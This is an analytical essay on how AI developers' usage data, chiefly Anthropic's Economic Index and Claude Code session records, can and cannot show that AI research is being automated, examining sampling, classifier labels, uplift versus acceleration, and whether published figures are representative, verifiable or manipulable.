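# Usage data published by AI developers as evidence of research automation

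## What usage data records and what it is asked to show

Usage data, also called telemetry, is the records that an AI developer's systems collect as people and programs use its models, such as what a customer typed, what the model returned, which files it changed, and how long it ran before someone intervened. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has published summaries of such records since February 2025, and other developers have also released figures. Google, for example, reports that AI generates half of its new code. Many readers first looked to these figures for evidence about jobs. People have since asked the narrower question of whether AI has begun to do AI research and development (AI R&D), the research and engineering that produce new AI models.

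*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes AI R&D as a sequence of activities in which people think up and rank research ideas, design experiments and write the code, run the experiments across many machines, and analyse the results. At the frontier, most of this happens inside a few firms, so outsiders have little information about it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged this in a November 2026 statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that because the research happens within the laboratories, outside observers and policy makers find it hard to tell how fast it is moving.

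People who agree about how AI companies use AI in their research still disagree about what that use means. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held an expert workshop on the subject in July 2025, and its report *When AI Builds AI* describes two interpretations of the growing use. Some observers take it as a sign that fully automated R&D is on the way, which could lead to a rapid rise in capabilities and a loss of human control. Others see a mundane extension of the software tools that researchers have always used.

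### Why benchmarks leave the question open

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, are the obvious source of evidence on research automation, and scores on them have climbed steeply. CORE-Bench gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and tests whether it can reproduce the results. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reports that models' success rate on this benchmark rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later.

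A benchmark score of this kind measures what a model can do on a task that someone else has chosen, specified and made easy to grade. Research at a laboratory is usually harder to specify and grade. Chan and colleagues point to its ambiguous objectives, longer time spans, coordination across projects and messy feedback, and they conclude that rising scores can show that automation is getting closer but not how far away it is. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from a research group that tracks AI progress, similarly contrasts fine-tuning a small, old language model with coordinating five projects at once, in a million lines of code and with no clear criterion of success. Benchmarks can also overstate ability when their tasks have leaked into the training data, and most test a model working alone, although companies mostly pair models with people.

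Better benchmarks would fix some of this. They would still not show whether a company uses the model for the work in question. A model may be able to run an experiment and yet sit idle, because checking its work takes too long or because nobody has connected it to the machines. Outsiders, moreover, can only test models they can reach, and the developers' best ones may be in use internally for months before release. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, allows that someone looking at Anthropic's public models alone could see one jump and otherwise an unchanged rate of progress. With the internal models added, he argues, that reading no longer works. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.)

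Anthropic concludes that public benchmarks "can't reveal" how much AI speeds up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from within companies like itself. The reasoning is sound, but it makes Anthropic the main source of evidence for its own claims.

Surveying researchers is cheap, but Chan and colleagues note that people may overrate a tool while it is new and underrate it once they are used to it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR's reasons included the sample size, the framing of the questions and its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

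Logs avoid some of these problems because they accumulate without anyone filling in a form and come from tasks that people actually had to do. In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, the first paper of Anthropic's Economic Index, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) argue that forecasts, controlled experiments and periodic surveys all fail to track real use as models change. They analyzed more than four million conversations using a classifier, here a language model that reads a transcript and assigns it to a category. Human readers would have needed years to do the same sorting. But a log covers only the conversation itself, and Handa and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data what people do with the model's output afterwards.

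### Three kinds of record

**Customers' conversations** come from people typing into a chat window and from businesses whose software calls the model through a programming interface (API). Anthropic (2026) describes conversations on its Claude.ai site as capturing consumers and its own first-party API as capturing mostly businesses. The developer holds every customer's transcripts, although Anthropic limits what its analysts get out of them. In the 2025 paper, a task appeared in the results only if at least fifteen conversations from at least five accounts involved it. Customers can see their own transcripts, and the public receives percentages. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) observed when the index began that only AI providers have a direct view of what people do with their tools.

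These conversations are only distantly related to AI research. Anthropic sorts them using O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations and the tasks each involves. The closest occupation Epoch AI could find in it was "Computer and Information Research Scientists". The first task listed for that occupation is analysing problems to develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anything a programmer does. A rise in delegated programming among customers may be some evidence of what is happening in the laboratories, but the data cannot distinguish AI research from other programming.

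**Coding-agent sessions** provide more detailed records. A coding agent is a model that reads, edits and runs code over many steps with limited human input, such as Anthropic's Claude Code. A record can include the first instruction, the files opened, the commands run, the errors, and each interruption by the user. Programmers at customer firms and the AI developer's own staff both produce these sessions. The programmer sees the raw session, and the developer may see it too, as far as its terms with the customer allow.

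Outsiders can track some AI use in coding independently, because programmers save their changes as "commits", many of which are public on the code-hosting site GitHub. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* put Claude Code's share of all public commits at 4.5%, or 2.6 million a week, in mid-2026. This count excludes private code, including the code a company uses to train its next model.

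**The developer's internal work records** cover the code its staff and agents merge into the shared codebase, their messages, and their planning documents. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic used Slack and other documentation to build its R&D Automation Index, an estimate of how much of its AI R&D Claude performs. These records bear most directly on whether AI research is being automated, but outsiders see them only by invitation. Anthropic invited METR's researchers to see such records in 2026 and used its right to redact non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR's assessors found most informative.

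The categories overlap. For example, an Anthropic researcher's Claude Code session is both a coding-agent session and an internal work record, and Anthropic has published figures from such sessions.

### Automation and augmentation

Published summaries of these records rely heavily on two terms from labour economics, automation and augmentation. Handa and colleagues trace the underlying idea to David Autor and his co-authors, who treated a job as a set of separate tasks, each of which a worker or a machine can perform. Automation means that a machine takes over a task the worker used to do, as when a ticket machine at a railway station sells the tickets a clerk once sold. Augmentation means that a machine makes the worker more productive at tasks the worker keeps, as when a power drill lets a carpenter hang more doors in a day.

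The distinction matters to economists because it bears on the demand for labour. Autor argued in 2015 that technologies that automate some tasks often complement people in others, and so raise demand for their work. Acemoglu and Restrepo added in 2018 that automation can create new tasks. Watching the machine would not reveal whether the clerk has lost the job or now spends the day helping travellers with problems the machine cannot handle.

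The Economic Index applies the terms "automation" and "augmentation" to single interactions with Claude. An interaction counts as automation when the user hands over the task with little input beyond instructions or error messages. It counts as augmentation when the user and model work on the task together, or when the user learns from the model or has it check work. The first paper found that 43% of interactions were automation and 57% were augmentation. These percentages don't measure employment, because the person behind an "automated" conversation may never have held the job associated with the task. Handa and colleagues mention nutrition questions, some of which come from dietitians and others from people wondering what to eat.

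Even a single session can be labeled either automation or augmentation. Suppose a researcher at an AI company has a training run that keeps crashing. She pastes the error message into a coding agent and asks for a fix. The agent spends forty minutes testing settings and proposes a change. She reads it, tells the agent to apply it to only one group of machines, and merges the result. A classifier will label the session automation if it gives most weight to the agent's forty minutes of work, but may label it augmentation if it gives weight to her review and correction. An economist could also choose either label, since the agent automated the debugging and augmented the researcher, who spent those forty minutes designing her next experiment.

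Epoch AI's scale for AI R&D runs from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI works with little or no human involvement). Its steps are finer, but borderline cases are still hard to rate. The session could be a 3, where AI does large chunks of the work under close direction, or a 4, where AI completes most of the task and a human supervises and approves. The rating depends largely on how much direction counts as "close."

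"AI R&D automation" has no settled definition either. Chan and colleagues define it as any use of AI to carry out parts of the research process, which includes the repaired training run. CSET defines it as any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI R&D, so the repaired run counts only if using AI sped up progress. Two people reading the same log can therefore agree on what happened but disagree about whether any of it was automation.

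### From use to faster progress

The inference from usage logs to faster AI progress has four steps: researchers use a model, the model does a share of their work, the researchers therefore produce more, and models therefore improve faster. Each step can be true while the next is false. If the better models then take on a larger share of the research, the process feeds itself, which is why people worried about recursive self-improvement watch usage figures.

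Heavy use of AI does not imply that AI does a large share of the research. At level 1 of Epoch AI's scale, AI is convenient for looking things up, brainstorming or polishing a write-up, but it does not change how the work proceeds or who does it. A researcher could have a hundred such conversations a week and still do all the research herself.

A large AI share of the work also does not imply a matching rise in output. If a researcher spends two days of a five-day week writing code, and an agent does all of that coding instantly, she can finish the same work in three days. Her output per day rises to about 1.7 times what it was, although AI does 100% of her coding. If she needs half a day to review the agent's code, the figure drops to about 1.4. Anthropic expects a similar effect across a company, where human review becomes the bottleneck if people cannot read code as quickly as Claude writes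 it. AI's share can also rise because agents take on extra work. Anthropic gives examples of jobs that staff would otherwise not have done, such as long-deferred cleanup. These jobs may be worth doing, but they do not free anyone's time.

The step from output to faster progress is the hardest to check, partly because "output" means several things. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent claimed about four times as much output with the model Mythos Preview as without any AI. This ratio of what a person or team produces with AI to what they produce without it is called uplift. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave a low-confidence guess of about 1.55 times for the effective speed-up of the staff's labour. Progress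 also depends on computing power for experiments. If researchers write ten times as many experiments for the same number of chips, most will wait in a queue.

The pace of AI ultimately depends on acceleration, meaning how many times faster models improve than in an earlier reference period. Acceleration can be far smaller than uplift. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, an account of METR's assessment, reports that staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. It also reports that the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The numbers cover different periods, so part of the gap may close as the newer models begin to affect progress. Even so, the two numbers are not interchangeable.

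One would expect models to improve faster if AI were doing much of the research. But they may also improve faster because a company has bought more chips or hired more people, so it takes further evidence to show that AI caused the faster trend. Chan and colleagues raise this problem for measures of computing efficiency, where several causes produce the same gain.

### Three tests for a published figure

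A reader needs to know whether a figure is representative, verifiable and open to manipulation before relying on it for any step of this argument.

A figure is *representative* if the records behind it resemble the activity that people use it to describe, so whether it is representative depends on the claim as much as on the data. The conversations in the first Economic Index paper came from individual users, since Anthropic left out business customers. They may describe individual use of Claude.ai very well, but they are a poor sample of AI use in companies and a worse one of AI use in AI laboratories.

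A figure is *verifiable* if someone with no stake in the result can check it against the raw records, or can apply the same method elsewhere and compare. Claude Code's share of public commits comes fairly close, because anyone can count the commits. The R&D Automation Index does not, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic itself acknowledges the industry has no standard method for such measurements. An outside review with heavy redactions falls in between, because readers can rely on the reviewer's judgement instead of the company's but cannot repeat the check.

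A figure is *manipulable* if the developer, its staff or its customers can change it without changing what it is supposed to measure. Lines of code are the clearest example. Anthropic says that it does not reward staff for the number of lines they write. This matters because a company that did could expect more lines whether or not it got more research. A developer can also influence figures less visibly, by changing the instructions given to its classifier, choosing which month to publish, or dropping a measure that has stopped looking good. Chan and colleagues warn of selective reporting even for ordinary benchmark results.

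The bias does not require bad faith, and its direction is not obvious. A high automation figure helps a developer advertise its product, but it may also alarm regulators and the public. Chan and colleagues suggest that researchers could have reputational reasons to understate how much AI takes part in high-stakes decisions.

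## Customers' conversations: the Anthropic Economic Index

The Economic Index is a usage-data index, a summary of usage data that a developer publishes repeatedly so that readers can compare periods. Its editions report the occupations and tasks for which people use Claude, and the split between automation and augmentation. The meaning of a change in that split depends on how Anthropic converts conversations into percentages.

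### From a chat to a percentage

Suppose Maya, who has a Pro account on Claude.ai, has written a script that trains a small neural network to recognise birds in photographs. The script crashes, so she pastes it into the chat with the error message and asks for a fix. Claude rewrites four lines. She runs the new version, gets a different error, and pastes that in as well. After a third round the script works, and she closes the window.

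A conversation can enter the index only if it is sampled. For the task and automation figures in the first paper, Handa and colleagues sampled one million Free and Pro plan conversations from 16 to 23 December 2024.

Anthropic sorts the sample with Clio, an internal tool in which Claude answers set questions about each transcript, such as what task the assistant performed. The model Claude 3.5 Haiku first screens each conversation by answering yes or no to whether it "possibly" involves an occupational task. Maya's conversation passes whether she studies birds for a living or for fun, because some people train neural networks at work. Handa and colleagues found that 23% of the conversations that passed were not for work, although most of these still resembled some occupation's tasks, such as planning a holiday, which resembles a travel agent's work.

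Clio next matches the conversation to a task. O\*NET lists nearly 20,000 tasks, too many for one prompt, so the researchers first arranged them in a tree. They converted each task description into a list of 768 numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings got similar numbers. They then put similar descriptions into groups of about forty and had Claude propose broader headings for each group. The tree has 12 headings at the top, 474 in the middle and 19,530 O\*NET tasks at the bottom. For each conversation, Claude starts at the top and picks one branch at each level until it reaches a task.

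With Maya's conversation, Claude would probably pick computing, then programming and debugging, then a task such as reviewing logs and code to find the source of a breakdown. It could instead pick data science and machine learning, but it has to choose the single most pertinent option. If it chooses debugging, the results won't show that the conversation involved a neural network. The researchers also tried allowing up to three tasks per conversation, which gave similar results overall.

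O\*NET links each task to one or more occupations, and occupations that share a task split the conversation equally. If four occupations involve reviewing logs, Maya's conversation counts as a quarter of a conversation for each. Clio then drops tasks with fewer than fifteen conversations or fewer than five accounts, which protects privacy and removes some statistical noise. Debugging easily meets this threshold, but a task that only a few specialists perform could be dropped, even if it is the one a reader wants to know about.

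To separate automation from augmentation, Claude classifies the transcript again and picks one of five modes:

- Directive: the user hands over a complete task with minimal interaction.
- Feedback loop: the user and Claude go back and forth, but the user mainly reports what happened when they tried the result.
- Task iteration: the user and Claude go back and forth, and the user refines what Claude produces.
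- Learning: the user wants an explanation more than a finished piece of work.
- Validation: the user has Claude check work that the user did.

The Index counts directive and feedback-loop conversations as automation, and task iteration, learning and validation as augmentation. Claude can also answer "None", and its instructions encourage it to do so freely when the pattern is unclear.

After her first message, Maya only reported errors, so her conversation is labeled a feedback loop, which counts as automation. Her half hour of running the script and copying error messages doesn't affect the label. If she had used that time to ask Claude to display the accuracy after each round and to handle larger photographs, she would have been refining its output, and the label would probably be task iteration, which counts as augmentation. When a conversation contains both patterns, Claude has to choose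 the more frequent one, so one or two extra messages can change the label.

If Maya later rewrites half the script in her own editor, the conversation still counts as automation. Handa and colleagues therefore suggest that the true augmentation share may be higher than the 57% they found.

### How accurate the labels are

Checking Claude's labels requires reading conversations, which Anthropic's privacy policy allows when users have submitted feedback on them. Reviewers checked the task labels on 150 such conversations and the mode labels on 150. They judged 95.3% of the top-level headings, 91.3% of the middle-level headings and 86% of the O\*NET tasks acceptable. They agreed that Claude had picked the best of the five mode labels in 90.7% of cases.

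That is a good result for such a fuzzy task, but the check was small. The result amounts to 136 of 150 conversations, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 85% to 94%. People who send feedback may be unusually pleased or annoyed, and Handa and colleagues acknowledge that these users' conversations likely differ from the rest. The reviewers also seem to have judged labels that Claude had already assigned. Having people label the conversations first, without seeing Claude's answer, would have been a harder test.

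The effect of the errors on the 57–43 split depends on which labels Claude got wrong, and the paper gives only the total error rate. Confusing learning with validation doesn't change the split, since both count as augmentation, but confusing task iteration with a feedback loop moves a conversation between augmentation and automation. If every error moved a conversation in the same direction, an error rate of 9% would shift the split by 9 points. That is unlikely, but most of the changes between editions are smaller than 9 points. A constant bias would cancel out in a comparison between two editions if Anthropic classified both the same way.

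Another check is more relevant to finding AI research in the index. The researchers took about 2.8 million conversations from late 2024, had Clio group similar ones into clusters, and matched the clusters to O\*NET tasks instead of matching each conversation. The correlation between the two methods' results was at least 0.95 for broad occupational categories, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The lowest correlation was 0.70 for individual occupations and 0.47 for individual tasks. The researchers attribute the weak agreement partly to near-duplicates in O\*NET, which lists troubleshooting a software problem and performing initial debugging separately. The index is therefore much more reliable for computing's overall share of Claude's use than for the share of any particular computing task.

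### The split from edition to edition

The table gives the split for the main editions. Anthropic also released an update in March 2025, which it describes as adding data from Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic, 2025).

| Edition | Conversations sampled | Split | Breaks in the series |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 1 million from Claude.ai, 16–23 December 2024 | Claude.ai: 57% augmentation, 43% automation | Starting point; Free and Pro plans only |
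| September 2025 | Seven days in August 2025 | Claude.ai: near parity. API: 77% automation | Adds the first-party API; newer model (Sonnet 4) |
| January 2026 | 1 million from Claude.ai and 1 million from the API, November 2025 | Claude.ai: 52% augmentation, 45% automation | Newer model (mostly Sonnet 4.5); adds five measures |
| March 2026 | 1 million, from Claude.ai and the API, 5–12 February 2026 | Claude.ai: 53% augmentation. API: sharp fall in automation | Newer models (Opus 4.5 and 4.6); Claude Code supplies a large share of the API sample |
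| June 2026 | Continuous sampling, including April and May 2026 | No overall split in the main text | Continuous sampling; chat combined with Cowork; new classifier for outputs |

In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's dashboard for the index listed its last update as 26 June 2026, so the June edition appears to be the latest.

The split between augmentation and automation on Claude.ai has changed little. Augmentation fell from 57% in December 2024 to about half in August 2025, and the marketing news site PPC Land reports 52% for November 2025 and 53% for February 2026. Claude improved a great deal over those fourteen months, so one might conclude that people like to stay involved however good the model gets.

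But the work that people delegate most readily may have left Claude.ai. The March report *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) describes coding moving from Claude.ai, where people mostly work alongside the model, to more automated workflows on the API. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computing and mathematical tasks rose by 14% on the API and fell by 18% on Claude.ai. Newcomers also brought more casual questions to the site. Between November and February, personal conversations rose from 35% to 42% of the total, and coursework fell from 19% to 12%, partly because of school holidays. The split could have held steady because people kept their habits, or because programmers left as casual users arrived.

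The API figures are even harder to compare. The September 2025 report put automation in API use at 77%. The March 2026 report recorded a sharp fall, even though it also describes API workflows as far more likely than chats to be directive. The most likely explanation is that Claude Code traffic had grown to a large share of the API sample. Claude Code breaks one coding job into many small API calls, and Anthropic's system labels each call as a separate task. PPC Land also attributes the fall to a change in how the system classifies workflows.

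For example, suppose an API sample contains 100 calls, 77 of them automated, and 100 calls from Claude Code are then added. If the classifier counts 50 of the new calls as automated, the overall share drops from 77% to 63.5%, even though none of the original customers has delegated any less.

Some of the changes on either platform may be seasonal. Until June 2026, each edition used a sample of about seven days. A week always includes a weekend, which matters because Anthropic found that personal use rises from around 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under 50% on weekends. (Cowork is an Anthropic product for longer tasks that Claude carries out over many steps.) But a one-week sample cannot average out seasonal differences. Tax-related conversations were eight times as common on 14 April, just before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. The first paper's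 sample came from the run-up to Christmas. Continuous sampling fixes this problem for future data but makes the new data less comparable with the old.

An automation figure can also rise because Anthropic adds a product to the sample or because customers switch to one. The June report rates Claude's autonomy in each conversation from 1 to 5, and Claude Code sessions score on average 0.37 points higher than chat and Cowork. About two thirds of this gap arises because people delegate more in Claude Code even when they want the same kind of output. For example, a blog post takes a median of 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork but a single prompt in Claude Code. A better model does not seem to be the main reason for the gap, because 0.26 points remain among sessions that all used Sonnet.

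The definitions of the modes may also have changed. The June report's example of a feedback loop is a user who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. Under the first paper's definitions, that conversation would be task iteration, which counts as augmentation, because the user is refining Claude's output. The example may just be loosely chosen, but if the classifier now follows it, some conversations have switched from augmentation to automation with no change in what people do. The shares may also be calculated from different totals. The first paper's two shares add up to 100% and those for November 2025 add up to 97%, perhaps because Anthropic now includes conversations that fit no mode.

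A high automation share also does not identify the most advanced users. In February 2026, customers who had signed up at least six months earlier iterated more and used the directive mode less than newer customers, although Anthropic had guessed that experienced customers would delegate more. They may have learned that checking and correcting Claude gets better results. They may also differ from newcomers in other ways, since early adopters were more technical and people who disliked Claude had stopped using it.

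### Difficulty, success and the productivity estimate

An automation label does not show whether the task was hard or whether Claude succeeded. Anthropic (2026) tried to capture this in its January report, *Economic primitives*, with five measures based on Claude's answers to questions about anonymised transcripts. Task complexity is how long a person would need to do the task without AI. Skill is how many years of education a person would need to understand the user's prompt and, separately, Claude's response. Autonomy is how much of the decision-making the user leaves to Claude, and purpose is whether the conversation is for work, education or personal use. Success is Claude's own judgement of whether the conversation achieved its aim. Maya's conversation might be classified as a two-hour task at university level, for personal use, with moderate autonomy and a successful result.

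The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that Claude succeeded at about 60% of API tasks that would take a person less than an hour, and about 45% of those that would take more than five hours. The API success rate fell to 50% for tasks of around 3.5 hours. On Claude.ai, the rate declined much more slowly as tasks got longer, and Anthropic estimated that it would reach 50% at around 19 hours.

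Anthropic attributes the difference to people being able to correct Claude along the way in a chat. If so, much of Claude's success on long tasks in late 2025 depended on someone steering it. People may also choose different tasks for the two products, or break a long task into pieces and bring Claude only the pieces they expect to go well. Many tasks in AI research take more than five hours, and the API figures suggest that delegating such tasks in a single request was still unreliable at the time. However, the sample predates Opus 4.5, and Anthropic expected later models to succeed more often.

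Anthropic used these success rates to revise an earlier estimate that wide adoption of AI could raise annual growth in US labour productivity by 1.8 percentage points. The earlier estimate did not account for failed attempts. Suppose a task takes two hours by hand and half an hour with Claude, so that a success saves 90 minutes. If Claude succeeds 60% of the time and a failed attempt saves nothing, the average saving is 54 minutes. Adjusting for success rates lowered Anthropic's estimate to between 1.0 and 1.2 percentage points a year. Also accounting for bottlenecks, which are essential tasks that AI cannot speed up, lowered it to between 0.6 and 0.8 points.

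Even the lower estimates could be too high, because a failed attempt can waste time. If each failure in the example wasted twenty minutes, the average saving would fall from 54 minutes to 46. But a failed attempt can also produce something useful, such as a half-working script.

The bigger worry is that Claude judges whether its own conversations succeeded. A user who gets a wrong answer and gives up may leave a transcript that looks much like one from a satisfied user with no more questions. The human checks in the first paper do not address this problem, since they covered tasks and modes and predate the success measure.

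The success rate also depends on the user. In the March report, users with at least six months' experience had a success rate about 5 percentage points higher than newer users. The gap was about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrow task, and about 4 points when it also controlled for model, purpose and country. A rise in measured success can therefore come from better models, more practised users or a different mix of customers.

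### Software work and the AI research within it

The index is fairly strong evidence that programmers are Claude's heaviest users and that a growing part of their use runs through products where people delegate more. Computing and mathematical occupations accounted for 37.2% of conversations in the first paper and still made up 35% on Claude.ai in February 2026, even after much coding had moved to the API. The same occupations employ about 4% of US workers. Anthropic describes software engineering as "by far in the lead" in almost every US state and every country.

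It is hard to tell how much of this use comes from AI researchers. Handa and colleagues put data science and machine learning at about 2% of conversations, but AI research's share could be more or less than that. The 2% could include an insurance analyst predicting claims, a student doing homework and, if the classifier ran again, Maya's conversation about her birds. An AI researcher who asks Claude to fix a crashing training run may be counted under debugging instead.

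Later editions add little. In the March report, Anthropic lists "AI research" among the types of request whose users had held their accounts longest, alongside revising manuscripts and startup fundraising, but does not say how common these requests were. In the June report, Anthropic found that requests to Claude Code about designing AI agents make up a larger share on weekends, when requests about backend architecture and API debugging decline. Some of the AI-related work in the logs is therefore probably for hobbies or side projects, and may have little to do with building the next generation of models.

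Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), published separately from the index in November 2026, comes closer. It analysed 207,000 research sessions and sorted them by field. According to *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, the sessions ran from 2 August to 30 September 2026 and about 78,000 of them came from Claude Code. Researchers in AI and machine learning make up 1.2% of the world's researchers but accounted for 5% of the research sessions in chat and Cowork and 15.2% of those in Claude Code, which is more than twelve times their share of the research population.

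This is good evidence that people who study AI use coding agents far more than other scientists do. It does not show how much of their research Claude performs, or whether they work near the frontier. Anthropic's system kept labels for field, subfield and task, which alone can't distinguish a doctoral student testing a small model from an engineer training a large one.

The task labels cover all the sciences together, but they are still informative. Data analysis made up 48.1% of the Claude Code research sessions and takes up 27.6% of researchers' working time. Coming up with ideas and hypotheses made up 2.1% of the sessions and takes up 7.1% of researchers' time. If AI researchers follow the same pattern, they use Claude Code far more to analyze data than to come up with ideas.

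## Coding-agent sessions

Suppose Maya gives her bird-recognition script to Claude Code instead of pasting it into a chat window. After she types one request, Claude opens the script, runs it, reads the error, edits a few lines, and repeats this until the script works. In the chat, Maya ran the script and did the copying herself, so the transcript held only what she chose to paste. Claude Code's log includes all of these steps because the software carried them out.

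A step is a *tool call*, in which the model sends an instruction to the program around it, such as to open a file or run a command. A *turn* is made up of the steps between a message from Maya and the point where Claude stops, and a session is a series of turns. The records also show how long each turn ran, how many lines of code Claude added or deleted, whether Maya approved each action or let them all run automatically, and whether she interrupted.

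Some programmers make their coding-agent sessions public, so outsiders can study them. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) classified nearly two million tool calls from such sessions. Calls that hand the user a finished plan make up only 0.1% of the total, but they are among the most common last steps before an agent stops, because users redirect the agent at that point, before it has changed any code. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines SWE-chat with chat histories that programmers had left in public code, for a total of 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects. For sessions on private code, which include most commercial work, outsiders depend on what AI developers publish.

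### Claude Code in its first months

Anthropic first compared its coding agent with its chat product in April 2025, when Claude Code was new. It analyzed 500,000 coding interactions from 6 to 13 April and gave the two products equal weight. Automation made up 79% of interactions on Claude Code and 49% on Claude.ai.

The 79% includes a lot of human involvement, since feedback loops count as automation. Feedback loops made up 35.8% of interactions on Claude Code and 21.3% on Claude.ai. Directive use made up 43.8% and 27.5%, respectively. The same task can fall into either mode depending on the product. Maya's three rounds of pasting errors were a feedback loop, but her single request to Claude Code would probably count as directive, even though the script and the fix are the same.

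Few users seem to have been doing AI research. JavaScript and TypeScript, which programmers use mainly for websites, made up 31% of the queries, and HTML and CSS another 28%. Python, the usual language for AI research, made up 14%, and that includes ordinary business data analysis. Anthropic also had Claude guess what kind of project each interaction served, and startups were the largest category on Claude Code, at 32.9%. The post gives the share for large enterprises as 13% in its summary and 23.8% further down. The 13% may be a mistake, since it is close to what the post implies for startups on Claude.ai. Across both products, about half of the interactions involved students, academics, hobbyists or people following tutorials.

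These numbers are useful mainly as a baseline, because the models and their users have since changed. Anthropic warned that agents make automation harder to distinguish from augmentation, and its later studies of Claude Code rely more on running time, approvals and decisions.

### How long the agent works alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long turns lasted in interactive Claude Code sessions, measured from when Claude started working to when it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

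Anthropic bases its interpretation on how smoothly turn length rose, including during weeks when no new model came out. If the model's ability were the only limit on how long it works, turn length should jump with each new model and stay flat in between. A model that works for 40 minutes in December could presumably have done so in October, so users in October were not letting it do all it could. Anthropic calls this a "deployment overhang" and cites its own staff's sessions as support. In those sessions, Claude succeeded more often on the hardest tasks while people stepped in less.

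Anthropic also compares the turn lengths with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. The 99.9th percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes. But METR's figure is how long a person would work, while the 42 minutes is how long Claude ran. Claude might finish a five-hour task in twenty minutes. The difference between the two figures therefore doesn't show how much ability goes unused, and Anthropic acknowledges that they are not directly comparable.

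The smoothness is better evidence, but it also has problems. The chart shows a seven-day average, which spreads any sudden jump over a week, and customers may take longer than that to change how they work with a new model. The line also isn't smooth throughout. It fell after mid-January and, according to the newsletter Latent Space, rebounded with the release of Opus 4.6, as one would expect if new models matter.

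Anthropic suggests that newcomers partly caused the January fall, since the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February. Suppose one turn in a thousand lasts more than 45 minutes, and newcomers then double the number of turns without running any long ones. Only one turn in two thousand now lasts that long, so the 99.9th percentile falls even though the original users have changed nothing. If heavy users made up a growing share of users in the autumn, that could have raised the percentile.

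Turn length can also change because of speed. Anthropic sells a fast mode for Opus 4.6 that produces output 2.5 times as quickly, which would cut a 45-minute turn to 18 minutes if Claude spent the whole turn writing. Splitting a job among several agents also shortens turns. A slow computer lengthens them, and so could a half-hour command, which is common when training a neural network.

Improvements to Claude Code are the hardest alternative to rule out. Anthropic says the product improves daily. If an update in November helped Claude keep track of long jobs, the model could not have done its December work in the October version of Claude Code. I still expect some overhang, because users are unlikely to find a model's limits on the day it comes out, but its size is hard to estimate from the chart.

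### Approvals and interruptions

Claude Code asks for permission before each action unless the user tells it to stop asking. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions, so their greater use of automatic approval doesn't necessarily mean they paid less attention.

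Anthropic explains this as a change in how people supervise. People who approve every step rarely need to interrupt because they can refuse the next one, while those who let Claude run have to stop it when it goes wrong. That seems right, although experienced users may also bring harder tasks, which need more correction. These users are also unusual, because the data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day.

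The number of interruptions is also a poor measure of Claude's mistakes. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), but 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. Claude also pauses on its own, and it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of these pauses, it offered the user a choice between approaches.

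On the API, Anthropic sees single tool calls and cannot reliably join them into sessions. It used Claude to classify about a million calls by whether a person was involved. Claude identified human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper bounds, because a manual check found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Anthropic also cannot see whether a person reviews the finished work in a customer's own software.

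### What the sessions are for

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier assigned each session to one of nine kinds of work. Building something new accounted for 25% of sessions and fixing something broken for 26%. Testing code and orchestrating other agents or automated pipelines together added 5%, for a total of about 56% spent writing and maintaining code. Operating software made up 17%, understanding existing systems and planning changes 14%, and analysing data and writing documents 13%.

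Anthropic checked these labels against records that Claude Code collects automatically. More than 90% of the sessions that the classifier had labeled as creating or modifying code showed lines added or deleted. This is a stronger check than asking another model to read the transcript. If Claude writes that it has updated a file when it hasn't, both models may label the session as modifying code. The line counts don't depend on what Claude writes, so they are unlikely to be wrong in the same session.

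The check would be weaker evidence if nearly all sessions changed some code, whatever their label. A line count also doesn't show whether the code was a fix or a new feature, or whether it was for a shop's product recommendations or a new way to train language models.

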